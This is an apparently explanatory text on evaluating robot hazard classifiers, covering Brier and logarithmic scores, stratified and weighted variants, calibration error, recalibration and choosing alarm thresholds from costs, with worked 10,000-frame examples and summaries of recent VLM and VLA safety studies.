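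Although the Brier score is strictly proper, it barely penalizes a classifier for understating a rare danger. A wrong report raises the average penalty by the square of the gap between *x* and *q*. Reporting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% therefore adds about 0.00008 per frame, while reporting 60% when the truth is 50% adds 0.01, over a hundred times as much. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper and penalizes understated dangers much more. When an unsafe frame got a prediction of 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.980 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. At 0.1%, they are 0.998 and 6.9. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, note that the Brier penalty cannot exceed 1 while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit. The drawback is that a single unsafe frame with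 a predicted probability of exactly 0 makes the whole logarithmic score infinite.

### Ten thousand frames worked through

Suppose a test has 10,000 frames, of which 400 (4%) are unsafe, close to the share in the recordings that Farooq and colleagues used. A hypothetical model gives 1,000 frames a probability of 0.32, and 320 of them are unsafe. It gives the other 9,000 frames a probability of 0.0089 (80/9,000), and 80 of them are unsafe. Each probability matches the share of unsafe frames in its group.

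| Frames | Number | Squared error per frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, predicted 0.32 | 320 | 0.68² = 0.4624 | 147.97 |
| Safe, predicted 0.32 | 680 | 0.32² = 0.1024 | 69.63 |
| Unsafe, predicted 0.0089 | 80 | 0.9911² = 0.9823 | 78.58 |
| Safe, predicted 0.0089 | 8,920 | 0.0089² = 0.00008 | 0.70 |
| All | 10,000 | | 296.89 |

Dividing by 10,000 gives a Brier score of 0.0297. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that a program that reports the prevalence *q* on every frame scores *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.0384 for the prevalence of 0.04 here. A program that reports 0 on every frame scores 0.04.

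The Brier skill score measures the improvement over the constant report:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the model) / (Brier score of always reporting the prevalence)

The skill here is 1 − 0.0297/0.0384, or about 0.23. A perfect model has a skill of 1, and a model worse than the constant report has a negative skill. Brier made a similar comparison with ten real rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained three times out of ten, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, which makes the skill about 0.55. He added that a forecaster does not know the frequency of rain in advance. A constant forecast of 20%, guessed from past weather, would have scored 0.44. The constant report in a skill score therefore has a slight advantage over a constant that a developer must choose before the test.

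Allan Murphy, the meteorologist whose history of Finley's tornado forecasts came up earlier, showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the frames that received the same prediction. For each group, let *n* be its size, *p* the prediction and *o* the share of its frames that are unsafe, and let *π* be the overall prevalence. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

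- Reliability = (1/*N*) × sum over groups of *n*(*p* − *o*)². It measures how far the predictions are from the observed frequencies, so, despite the name, a low value is good.
- Resolution = (1/*N*) × sum over groups of *n*(*o* − *π*)². It is large when the groups differ a lot in how dangerous they are.
- Uncertainty = *π*(1 − *π*). It depends only on the test set.

In the example, reliability is 0 because both predictions match the observed frequencies. Resolution is 0.1 × (0.32 − 0.04)² + 0.9 × (0.0089 − 0.04)² = 0.0087, and uncertainty is 0.0384. The score is 0 − 0.0087 + 0.0384 = 0.0297, as before.

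Now suppose a second model separates the frames in the same way but reports 0.90 for the 1,000 suspicious ones. Reliability rises to 0.1 × 0.58² = 0.0336 and the Brier score to 0.0633, which is worse than the 0.04 of a program that never reports danger. With the threshold anywhere between 0.0089 and 0.32, both models raise the same alarms, with a recall of 80% and a precision of 32%. A developer can fix the second model's probabilities by converting every 0.90 to 0.32. Such a conversion cannot fix low resolution, because the model has put frames with different levels of danger into the same group.

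Because the Brier score combines both qualities in one number, classifiers with equal scores can differ in ability. Prati and Johari construct two sets of predictions for four cases and three labels, both with a Brier score of 0.271. The AUROC averaged over the labels is 0.72 for one set and 0.44, which is worse than guessing, for the other. They also point out that resolution ignores direction. A classifier that reports 1 on every safe frame and 0 on every unsafe frame has the highest possible resolution, and its failure appears only in the reliability term, which reaches 1.

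Murphy's split needs several frames with the same prediction. A neural network usually outputs a slightly different number for every frame, so each group contains one frame and its observed share is 0 or 1. Reliability then equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, however good or bad the network is. Testers therefore sort similar predictions into bins, but the three parts then give exactly the Brier score of a rounded classifier, which outputs the average prediction in each bin and can score better or worse than the original. Prati and Johari also describe a split that needs no bins, built on earlier statistical work. The tester fits the best non-decreasing curve from predictions to outcomes, and reliability is how much the Brier score drops when the curve's values replace the predictions.

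When predictions match frequencies exactly, the skill score equals a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient that Canay (2026), in *SoftMCC*, computes from probabilities instead of alarms. In this version, an unsafe frame with a prediction of 0.32 counts as 0.32 of a hit and 0.68 of a miss. The example has about 103 hits, 297 misses, 297 false alarms and 9,303 correct all-clears, which gives a coefficient of 0.227. This equals the skill score even before rounding. Canay warns that the two numbers can also agree for a model whose probabilities are wrong.

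### Why a useless alarm looks excellent

A switched-off alarm gets a Brier score of 0.04 when 4% of frames are unsafe, which looks excellent on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. When one frame in 10,000 is unsafe, it scores 0.0001. As with accuracy, unsafe frames can contribute at most their prevalence to the score.

Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, found the same problem in medical imaging, where most findings are rare. They trained a neural network on two public collections of chest X-rays. By the ordinary Brier score, the network seemed about equally good at detecting common and rare findings, but its score on the positive images alone was much worse for the rare ones. They also reviewed 68 published articles on chest X-ray classifiers, and about 90% reported no measure that would reveal wrong probabilities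 if their order was right.

A raw Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing the share of unsafe frames in the test set. A score of 0.10 corresponds to a skill score of 0.6 when half the frames are unsafe and −1.6 when 4% are.

Adding classes further reduces the hazard's share of the score. On the recordings that Farooq and colleagues used, a program that always reports the overall class shares as its probabilities scores 0.426 on Brier's original formula, and the unsafe class accounts for 0.039 of that, about a tenth. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that predictions for such rare events barely affect the score, which can lead testers to prefer a naive system.

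### Scoring unsafe and safe frames separately

Wallace and Dahabreh proposed a remedy in 2012, the stratified Brier score, which computes the Brier score separately on the truly dangerous and the truly safe cases:

unsafe part = average of (1 − *p*)² over the unsafe frames

safe part = average of *p*² over the safe frames

For the model in the example, the unsafe part is (147.97 + 78.58)/400 = 0.566 and the safe part is (69.63 + 0.70)/9,600 = 0.007. A classifier that reported a probability of about 0.25 on every unsafe frame would get about the same unsafe part. A reader could not tell this from the overall score of 0.0297.

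The table below compares the model with six other ways of scoring the same 10,000 frames. The last column is the sum of the two parts, which Mosquera and colleagues call the balanced Brier score.

| Report | Brier score | Skill | Unsafe part | Safe part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.040 | −0.04 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Always 0.04 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.922 | 0.002 | 0.923 |
| Model: 0.32 or 0.0089 | 0.030 | 0.23 | 0.566 | 0.007 | 0.574 |
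| Exaggerated: 0.90 or 0.0089 | 0.063 | −0.65 | 0.204 | 0.057 | 0.262 |
| Bare labels: 1 or 0 | 0.076 | −0.98 | 0.200 | 0.071 | 0.271 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | −5.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Always 1 | 0.960 | −24 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

If a classifier outputs only labels, its Brier score is its error rate (here 7.6%, for an accuracy of 92.4%). The unsafe part of its stratified score is the share of hazards it misses, and the safe part is its false-alarm rate. The stratified score therefore extends recall and the false-alarm rate to classifiers that report probabilities.

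Like recall and the false-alarm rate, the two parts don't change with the mix of frames, provided the classifier treats each kind of frame as before. The overall score is their average weighted by prevalence, 0.04 × 0.566 + 0.96 × 0.007 = 0.030. On a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe frames, the same model's Brier score would be (0.566 + 0.007)/2 = 0.287. Always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25 on that set, so the model's skill would fall from 0.23 to −0.15. The model would still separate safe from unsafe frames equally well, but a prediction of 0.32 would be far too low, because about 92% of the frames that receive it would be unsafe. Many robot benchmarks have roughly equal classes, and on those a classifier with accurate probabilities for ordinary corridors could score worse than a constant prediction.

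### The objection that the unsafe part rewards crying wolf

The unsafe part of the score ignores safe frames, so a classifier that reports 1 for every frame gets a perfect 0. The unsafe part is not a proper scoring rule, because a classifier that estimates a 32% chance that a frame is unsafe gets its best expected score by reporting 100%. A developer who minimised this part would build a classifier that flags every frame. The safe part has the opposite fault, since a classifier that always reports 0 gets a perfect score on it.

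One reply is to publish the two parts together, as careful testers do with recall and the false-alarm rate. Readers then see that the program that always reports 1 has a safe part of 1.000 as well as a perfect unsafe part. Prati and Johari support this reply by proving that a measure built from the prevalence and the two parts is unaffected by changes in prevalence exactly when it uses only the two parts. Weighting the parts by the prevalence gives the ordinary Brier score, which is proper, so a tester can publish all three numbers and let readers recompute the overall score for their own site.

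In the table, the exaggerating model scores better on the unsafe part (0.204 against 0.566) and the honest model scores better on the safe part (0.007 against 0.057), so the two parts together do not show which model is better.

A poor unsafe part also doesn't prove that a classifier underestimates danger. The model in the example has an unsafe part of 0.566 even though its probabilities are exactly right, because it cannot tell the 320 unsafe frames from the 680 safe ones that look like them. Prati and Johari make the same point about a forecaster who always reports the true prevalence. Wallace and Dahabreh did introduce the stratified score because they had found that classifiers systematically give rare classes too little probability, even when overall calibration looks good. But to find out whether a particular classifier does this, a tester has to compare its predictions with observed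 frequencies.

### Weighting the classes or the thresholds

Adding the two parts gives a single number that a developer can optimise. Mosquera and colleagues suggest using the sum both for evaluation and as a training objective, but it is not proper either. In the table, the honest model gets 0.574, while a program that always reports 0.5 without using the camera gets a better (lower) score of 0.500.

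A model that separates the frames as in the example gets the lowest possible sum, 0.230, by reporting probabilities of 0.92 and 0.18 instead of 0.32 and 0.0089. The sum is in effect twice the Brier score on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe frames, and 0.92 and 0.18 are the correct probabilities for that test. A model trained on the sum therefore learns probabilities for data in which half the frames are unsafe.

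The same distortion can come from the training data. Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016), in *Reviving Threshold-Moving*, warn that rebalancing the classes before training can make a classifier's probabilities less accurate. They recommend training on the natural mix of classes and adjusting the decision threshold afterwards. About half of the training pairs for the guard *EMBGUARD* are risky, so if a guard like it reports a probability, that probability is likely to be too high in a home where few actions are dangerous.

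More generally, a developer can multiply the penalty on unsafe frames by a weight *w*. Prati and Johari trace scores of this kind to research on predicting medical risk. If a frame's true probability of being unsafe is *q*, the report with the lowest expected penalty is *wq*/(*wq* + 1 − *q*). If unsafe frames count ten times as much as safe ones, the best report for a frame with a 4% chance of being unsafe is 29%. With any weight other than 1, a classifier can lower its expected penalty by overstating or understating the probability.

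*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) gives a way to favour rare hazards without this side effect. It starts from the fact that the Brier score is an average over alarm thresholds. Suppose that at each threshold *c* between 0 and 1, a false alarm costs *c* and a miss costs 1 − *c*. The classifier's average cost per frame, taken over all thresholds, is then half the Brier score. For example, an unsafe frame with prediction *p* is missed at every threshold above *p*, so its average cost is the area under 1 − *c* from *p* to 1, which is (1 − *p*)²/2.

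The ordinary Brier score is an odd choice for robots because half of the thresholds it averages over are above 0.5, where a false alarm counts as worse than a miss. *Weighted Brier Score* therefore gives different thresholds different weights. The result is still proper because reporting the true probability gives the best expected score at each threshold, and so also in any weighted average of them.

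A simple weighting of this kind counts only thresholds up to 0.2, where a miss is treated as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. On the 10,000 frames, this weighting raises the model's skill against a constant report of 0.04 from 0.23 to 0.57. The exaggerating model, whose ordinary skill was −0.65, also gets 0.57, because the two models raise the same alarms at every threshold that counts. The score therefore doesn't penalise exaggeration that has no effect on the robot's behaviour, which is reasonable if the probability only triggers a stop but a mistake if a person reads the number and acts on it.

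### Brier scores in recent robot studies

Two recent studies of robot policies report Brier scores for predictions of task success, not danger. Zollo and Zemel studied vision-language-action models that output each movement as a series of tokens. Before the robot's first movement, they averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and treated the average as the model's confidence that it would complete the task. They tested 22 combinations of model and task suite, with 500 simulated trials each.

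In all four families of models, the Brier score rose roughly in step with the failure rate. Part of that is arithmetic, because a policy that always reports its overall success rate as its confidence scores 0.09 if it succeeds 90% of the time and 0.21 if it succeeds 70% of the time. In both cases, the confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures. Zollo and Zemel checked their results against constant predictions and concluded that the match between average confidence and success rate explains part of the pattern but not all of it.

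They also averaged the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction. The Brier score improved in five of six settings and got slightly worse in the sixth. Expected calibration error, which measures only the gap between confidence and success rate, improved more, by up to about 40%. Averaging seems to bring confidence closer to the actual success rate but to do less to separate the runs that will fail from those that will succeed.

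The Brier score of the policy's confidence improved sharply between the start of a task and about halfway through, then levelled off or got worse. Zollo and Zemel's explanation for the late decline is that a policy can be sure of its next movement after it has already made success impossible, for instance by knocking over the bottle it was meant to pick up. When they averaged all the confidence values up to each moment, the Brier score kept improving to the end, while expected calibration error generally got worse. The averages separated failed runs from successful ones better but stayed far too high on the failed runs. In Murphy's terms, the gain in resolution outweighed the loss in reliability.

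Many newer policies produce smooth movements directly and have no token probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of success from such a policy's activations. It assigns a random list of +1s and −1s to each moment of the successful demonstrations and trains a small network to predict the list from the activations at that moment. If many demonstrations passed through similar states, their random lists largely cancel out and the network's output is close to zero. The output is large in unfamiliar states because there is little to cancel. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after it. A simple curve, fitted on a small set of runs with known outcomes, then converts the scores so far into a probability of success.

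Huang and colleagues report that their method gave better estimates on simulated tasks than the alternatives they tried, as measured by the Brier score, expected calibration error and the logarithmic score. One alternative always predicts the average success rate. Comparing the method with it tests whether the method can tell a good run from a bad one or has only learned how often the policy succeeds.

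Adapting either study to rare hazards would take far more trials. If a robot encountered a hazard in 1% of 500 runs, the stratified Brier score for the unsafe class would be based on only five runs.

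## Calibration, and using probabilities to set an alarm threshold

A classifier is calibrated if events it gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. A tester can check this only for groups of frames, because a single frame is either unsafe or not. Murphy's reliability term measures calibration for predictions of danger. Studies of VLMs more often report the expected calibration error (ECE), which usually compares a model's confidence in the label it chose with how often that label is right. A model that never raises an alarm can still score perfectly on that comparison.

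### Reliability diagrams and the two usual errors

To draw a reliability diagram, a tester sorts frames into bins by the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gave the label it chose. For each bin, the tester plots the share of correct labels against the average confidence. The classifier is calibrated in bins whose points fall on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the classifier is right less often than its confidence implies.

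Here is an invented example with 1,000 frames. The classifier has two labels, so its confidence is never below 0.5.

| Confidence | Frames | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 700 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the frames:

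ECE = sum over bins of (*n*/*N*) × |share correct − average confidence|

The expected calibration error here is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.046. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.15.

Both numbers depend on the bins. If the tester puts all 1,000 frames in one bin, the average confidence is 0.906, the share correct is 0.89, and ECE falls to 0.016. The classifier's confidence is too low in its lowest bin and too high in the others, and a single bin lets these errors cancel. Very small bins can inflate ECE instead. A model that always reports 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but with one frame per bin, the gap is 0.2 on the correct frames and 0.8 on the others, so its ECE is 0.32. MCE is even more sensitive to small bins, because one wrong frame at confidence 0.55, alone in its bin, makes MCE at least 0.55.

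Bins of equal width work badly for a model whose confidence is nearly always high, since almost every frame lands in the top bin. Zollo and Zemel sort the predictions by confidence and divide them into bins with equal numbers of predictions. Every bin then has enough cases for a fairly stable estimate, but averaging over a large bin can hide a small group of bad predictions. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.90 on 100 frames and is right on only 30 of them, a gap of 0.60. If those frames share a bin with 900 others on which a confidence of 0.92 is accurate, the bin's gap is 0.06. The group adds the same amount to ECE either way, but MCE no longer reflects the 0.60 gap.

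### A perfect score with a recall of zero

Suppose 400 of 10,000 frames are unsafe. A program that answers "safe" on every frame with a confidence of 0.96 is right 96% of the time. Its confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE and MCE are both 0. But it misses all 400 unsafe frames, so its recall on the unsafe class is also 0.

The same trick works on the recordings that Farooq and colleagues used, where answering "safe" for every frame with a confidence of 0.716 gives an ECE of 0 on the pooled frames. But good calibration on a mixture of places does not guarantee good calibration in any one of them. The program's confidence is 19 points too low on HuRoN, 12 points too high on the PAL Robotics recordings and 24 points too high on CrowdBot.

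A partial remedy is to bin the frames by the predicted probability of one class, whatever label the classifier chose. The class-wise calibration error for that class is

sum over bins of (*n*/*N*) × |share truly in the class − average predicted probability of the class|

Averaging this over the classes would hide the error on a rare class, so a hazard test should report the figure for the unsafe class separately. Consider a program that gives every frame 0.716 for "safe", 0.284 for "potentially unsafe" and 0 for "unsafe". Its ordinary ECE is still 0, but its error on the unsafe class is 0.041. This is the largest error a classifier can make by understating danger on these recordings, because only 4.1% of the frames are unsafe and no prediction can go below zero. The error is therefore easier to judge beside the prevalence than on a scale from 0 to 1.

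A classifier can be useless even if its class-wise calibration error is 0. This happens if it assigns every frame the same probabilities, equal to each class's overall share of the frames, and so labels everything "safe". Calibration errors measure only whether probabilities match frequencies, so a tester needs another measure, such as AUROC or recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, to find out whether a classifier separates dangerous frames from safe ones.

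A reliability diagram for the unsafe class plots the share of frames that are actually unsafe against the predicted probability of danger. It needs narrow bins near zero, because nearly all the predictions lie there and a robot's alarm threshold usually does too.

| Predicted probability of danger | Frames | Truly unsafe | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | 8,000 | 20 | 0.0025 |
| 0.03 | 1,000 | 110 | 0.11 |
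| Both together | 9,000 | 130 | 0.0144 |

The average prediction over all 9,000 frames is also 0.0144, so a single bin from 0 to 0.1 shows perfect calibration. But a system that sounds the alarm above 5% would miss 1,000 frames whose true hazard probability is 11%. Bins whose edges rise by a factor of about three (0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3) would reveal this error, ideally with one edge at the threshold the robot will use.

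### Confidence in the three navigation models

Farooq and colleagues tested whether the confidence of their three VLMs was higher when the label was right. For every configuration, they calculated the correlation between a frame's highest class probability and whether the model's label was correct (1 or 0). A positive correlation is useful because it means that higher confidence tends to go with correct labels.

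| Model | Camera frames in the history | Images only | With odometry and LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2 to 32 | 0.29 to 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2 to 32 | 0.06 to 0.29 | 0.09 to 0.25 |
| InternVL | 2 and 4 | −0.03 (4 frames only) | about 0.02 |
| InternVL | 6 to 24 | −0.02 to −0.09 | −0.03 to −0.18 |
| InternVL | 26 to 32 | −0.47 to −0.52 | 0.09 to 0.13 |

The paper gives no correlation for InternVL at four of the image-only histories. Three other measures, based on how the probability spreads over the three labels, showed nearly the same pattern.

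Qwen's confidence correlated with its correctness at every history length, but only modestly, at about 0.3. Much of that correlation may come from the safe frames. With a history of 32 camera frames, Qwen labelled 92% of the safe frames correctly and none of the unsafe ones, so higher confidence on ordinary empty scenes could by itself produce a positive correlation. The correlation doesn't show how much probability Qwen gave to "unsafe" on the 1,419 unsafe frames, which an alarm would depend on.

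InternVL with 26 to 32 images was much more confident in its wrong labels than in its right ones. Going from 24 to 26 images barely changed its accuracy (50.1% to 50.7%), but the correlation between confidence and correctness fell from −0.03 to −0.50. One possible reason is that InternVL was very confident whenever it answered "potentially unsafe" and used that label on many safe frames. At the same history lengths, the correlation turns positive when the prompt includes sensor readings, so a developer can't simply treat high confidence as a sign of error, as they could if the correlation were stable at −0.5. With 26 images and no sensor readings, a robot that slowed down whenever InternVL was unsure would do so mostly when the label was right.

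A correlation between confidence and accuracy doesn't measure calibration. If a model outputs 0.4 on frames where it is right 90% of the time and 0.3 on frames where it is right half the time, the correlation is positive but the probabilities are far off. Farooq and colleagues also computed expected and maximum calibration error (ECE and MCE). With images alone, Qwen's ECE was significantly lower than that of both other models at 13 of the 16 history lengths. With sensor readings, it did not beat both at any length. Across all configurations, Qwen ranked first, LLaVA second and InternVL third. The paper's main text gives these rankings without the ECE values, so Qwen could still be poorly calibrated despite ranking first.

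All of these figures describe confidence in the chosen label, not the probability of danger. A classifier that is 90% sure a corridor is safe and one that is 90% sure of a collision have the same confidence. A rule that stops the robot whenever confidence falls below 0.7 would stop it in harmless but ambiguous scenes and let it keep driving when the classifier confidently labels a hazard safe. Farooq and colleagues similarly point out that uncertainty can mean a scene is ambiguous without meaning it is dangerous. They suggest combining confidence with the predicted label and the time left before the event.

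*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* observes that developers who use a VLM to choose among a robot's candidate actions often assume, without checking, that it is calibrated, and that overconfident judgments can make the choices worse.

### A safety score that stayed high near collisions

A score can track danger well in ordinary situations but fail in the rarest ones. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used safety scores from a vision-language model (VLM), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, to help train a driving policy in simulation. The VLM received one front-camera image and the car's speed, and returned a score from 0 to 1. The prompt gave reference scores of 1.0 for an empty highway, 0.5 for a pedestrian near the kerb, 0.3 for a red light, and 0 to 0.1 for an imminent crash or blocked view.

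Qu and colleagues compared the scores with a simulator-computed cost that depends in large part on collision risk. On average, the score fell as the cost rose. But when the cost exceeded 0.9, which usually means that a collision is imminent or has already happened, the score could stay unexpectedly high. The researchers offer two explanations. First, VLMs are weak at recognising accidents they were not trained on, especially in simulated scenes. Second, most of the data came from expert driving agents that rarely crashed, so the few collisions were unusual ones, such as being hit from behind, which a front camera cannot show.

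To fix this, Qu and colleagues cap the score at 0.4 whenever the simulator's cost is above 0.9, and the policy learns from the capped scores. The cap is mild. On the prompt's scale, 0.4 stands for a yellow light or a car ahead that is braking hard, so a crash can still score as safer than a red light. (The paper describes 0.4 as "danger", but the prompt uses that word for 0.2.) Because the cap relies on the simulator's cost, it can correct training labels but can't protect a car on the road. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't use the VLM while driving.

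They also call the score a safety probability, which can be misread to mean that one minus the score is the chance of an accident. A car approaching a red light does not have a 70% chance of an accident. One minus the score shouldn't be used to set an alarm threshold until somebody has compared it with how often accidents follow. That comparison would be limited by the same shortage of crashes. An average weighted by the number of frames, as in ECE, would give the highest-cost states almost no influence, even though they matter most.

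### Repairing the probabilities

Recalibration learns a function that converts a classifier's reported probabilities into more accurate ones, without changing the classifier. Learning the function requires labelled data that the classifier did not train on. But recalibration can't separate hazards from the safe scenes that the classifier confuses with them.

Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, *T*. For two classes, it divides the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by *T* and converts the result back to a probability. A *T* above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5 and a *T* below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1, but no value of *T* can move a probability across 0.5. This makes temperature scaling a poor fit for some rare-hazard problems. For example, if a guard is trained on equal numbers of safe and dangerous cases but hazards are rare in use, its log-odds are all too high by about the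 same amount. Correcting them means subtracting a constant, which dividing by *T* can't do.

In the version of Platt scaling that Zollo and Zemel describe, a reported confidence *c* becomes 1/(1 + e^(−(*αc* + *β*))), where *β* is a shift. The tester chooses *α* and *β* to minimise the logarithmic score on held-out data. Their robot policies produce a separate probability for each part of a movement, and they found the policies overconfident on some parts and underconfident on others, so they fit a separate *α* and *β* for each part. A tester could do the same for each hazard type in a classifier, provided each type has enough examples.

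A shortage of unsafe examples limits any such correction. If the held-out data contain 20 unsafe frames and the tester estimates a separate correction for each of ten bins, a bin gets two unsafe frames on average, and adding or removing one changes its estimate by half. Fitting two parameters shared by all the frames gives much steadier estimates but imposes a fixed shape on the correction. Twenty consecutive frames of the same near-collision also carry less information than 20 separate events.

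The distortion often comes from efforts to make the classifier notice rare hazards. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* trains its collision estimates with focal loss because collisions are rare. Focal loss shrinks the penalty on cases that the model already gets nearly right. In its usual form, the penalty for reporting a probability *x* that a case is unsafe is −(1 − *x*)² ln *x* if the case is unsafe and −*x*² ln(1 − *x*) if it is safe. If the true probability is 4%, reporting about 23% minimizes the expected penalty. A robot that stops above 5% would therefore stop on ordinary frames whose true risk is below that threshold.

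The researchers counter this with an extra calibration term during training and temperature scaling afterwards. In simulation, the calibration term cut ECE by a factor of 3.5 without reducing the model's ability to tell risky actions from safe ones. The full system missed 14% of collisions, down from 21%. The abstract describes this result as "at matched recall", which can't mean recall on collisions, since that rose from 79% to 86%. Separate hard checks on the robot's geometry and limits can reject an action whatever probability the model gives it.

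#### Moving a classifier to a place with fewer hazards

Calibration also breaks when prevalence changes, because a frame's odds of being unsafe start from the prevalence odds, just as the odds after an alarm did earlier. If the safe frames and the unsafe frames each look the same as before, the correction is

new odds = old odds × (prevalence odds at the new site) / (prevalence odds in the old data)

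A model trained on the balanced version of the 10,000-frame example gives its two groups of frames probabilities of 0.92 and 0.18. At 4% prevalence, the odds of a hazard are 1 to 24, instead of 1 to 1 in the balanced version. Dividing the model's odds of 0.92/0.08 = 11.5 by 24 gives 0.48, which is a probability of 0.32. The same division turns 0.18 into about 0.009. These are the correct values from the previous section, and the tester needed no new labels to get them.

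The developer needs an estimate of the new site's prevalence, and the images within each class must look similar to those in training. If the new building also has darker corridors, the correction is incomplete. Collell and colleagues assume that class shares are the same in training and use, so their method does not cover a move to a site with a different prevalence.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

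Suppose a false alarm costs *F*, a missed hazard costs *M*, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a frame has probability *p* of being unsafe, sounding the alarm costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and staying silent costs *pM*. The alarm is cheaper when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048.

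In the 10,000-frame example, the model gives 1,000 frames a hazard probability of 0.32 and the other 9,000 a probability of 0.0089, and both match the actual hazard rates. The table counts each miss as 20 false alarms.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 96.0% | 0% | 8,000 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 80 | 680 | 92.4% | 80% | 2,280 |
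| 0.048 | 320 | 80 | 680 | 92.4% | 80% | 2,280 |
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 9,600 | 4.0% | 100% | 9,600 |

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.048 without changing the model cuts the total cost by more than two thirds, although accuracy falls by 3.6 points.

In this example, the operator needs only a rough estimate of how many times worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to stop needlessly, because any ratio between about 2 and 111 leads to the same alarms. The ratio matters more for classifiers with more varied probabilities, but the operator still has to choose a threshold, and every threshold implies a ratio. A threshold of 0.5, for example, implies that a collision is as bad as a needless stop.

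The formula also assumes that an alarm prevents the harm. If the robot brakes late and the alarm prevents only half the harm, *M* should count only that half. A ratio of 20 then becomes 10, and the threshold rises from 0.048 to 1/11, or 0.091. Costs per event also make more sense for a robot than costs per frame, and the next section covers how to count events.

#### When the probabilities are wrong

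Errors in the probabilities matter only if they move frames across the threshold. At a threshold of 0.048, the exaggerating model from the previous section still costs no more than the accurate one. The model trained on balanced data does much worse because both of its values, 0.92 and 0.18, are above the threshold. It sounds the alarm on all 10,000 frames, at a cost of 9,600. The prevalence correction reduces the cost to 2,280.

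A developer could skip recalibration, try every threshold on held-out frames and keep the one with the lowest total cost. For the uncorrected balanced model, any threshold between 0.18 and 0.92 would tie for lowest. This method is simple and doesn't need accurate probabilities, but the developer has to repeat it whenever the costs or the prevalence change. That is why Collell and colleagues prefer a model with accurate probabilities and a threshold that can be set later. The section on sample sizes covers thresholds with a statistical guarantee on the number of misses.

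At a site with very few hazards, the cost rule can imply that a robot should never sound its alarm. If one frame in 1,000 is unsafe, the correction turns 0.32 into 0.011, which is below the threshold of 0.048. In 10,000 frames with 10 hazards, using the alarm would produce some 708 false alarms and two misses. With each miss counted as 20 false alarms, that totals about 748, compared with 200 for never sounding the alarm. A miss would have to be more than about 88 times as bad as a false alarm before this classifier was worth switching on. If the operator finds it absurd never to sound the alarm, the ratio of 20 was probably too low. Otherwise the site needs a better classifier.

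A threshold chosen without weighing misses against false alarms still implies that one miss is as bad as some number of false alarms. Collell and colleagues show that a classifier maximises balanced accuracy by dividing each class's probability by that class's prevalence and picking the class with the largest result. With two classes, this means sounding the alarm whenever the probability of danger exceeds the prevalence of danger. If 4% of frames are unsafe, this threshold weighs one miss as heavily as 24 false alarms. If one frame in 10,000 is unsafe, it weighs one miss as heavily as 9,999. F1 has no simple optimal threshold, and for it they suggest the midpoint between the prevalence and 0.5. At 4% prevalence the midpoint is 0.27, which weighs one miss as heavily as only 2.7 false alarms.

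#### Thresholds in two recent systems

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift* (Ghaleb, Allahloh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a robot policy's risk of failure while the policy runs. Depending on the risk, the system lets the policy continue, pauses to look again or switches to a fallback planner. It was tested in simulation on two long tasks, with blocked views and changes to lighting, textures and sensors. Average success rose from 57.5% without the system to 77.2% with it, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.303 to 0.100.

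That comparison adds the gate and the calibration together, so it can't show which of them raised success. Another result in the same study suggests that much of the gain came from intervening at all. A system with an aggressive threshold and no calibration had better success and collision figures than the calibrated one, but it intervened 21.6 times per run instead of 11.5. Whether about ten fewer interruptions per run are worth the extra failures depends on how much harm each does, and the researchers do not claim that their calibrated version is always better. An ECE of 0.1 also means that predicted probabilities differ from observed frequencies by ten percentage points on average. If the gap is as large among the low predictions, the calibration is far too coarse for a threshold of 0.048.

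In the household benchmark of Lu and colleagues, a VLM must end its answer with "Safe" or "Unsafe". It picks the more likely word, which sets an implicit alarm threshold at a probability of 0.5 for "Unsafe", or log-odds of 0. Lu and colleagues reduced their small model's false alarms by adding the logarithmic score on that word as a training term, which they call calibrating the verdict boundary. This term trains the model to give the right probability for a benchmark where half of the instructions are hazardous.

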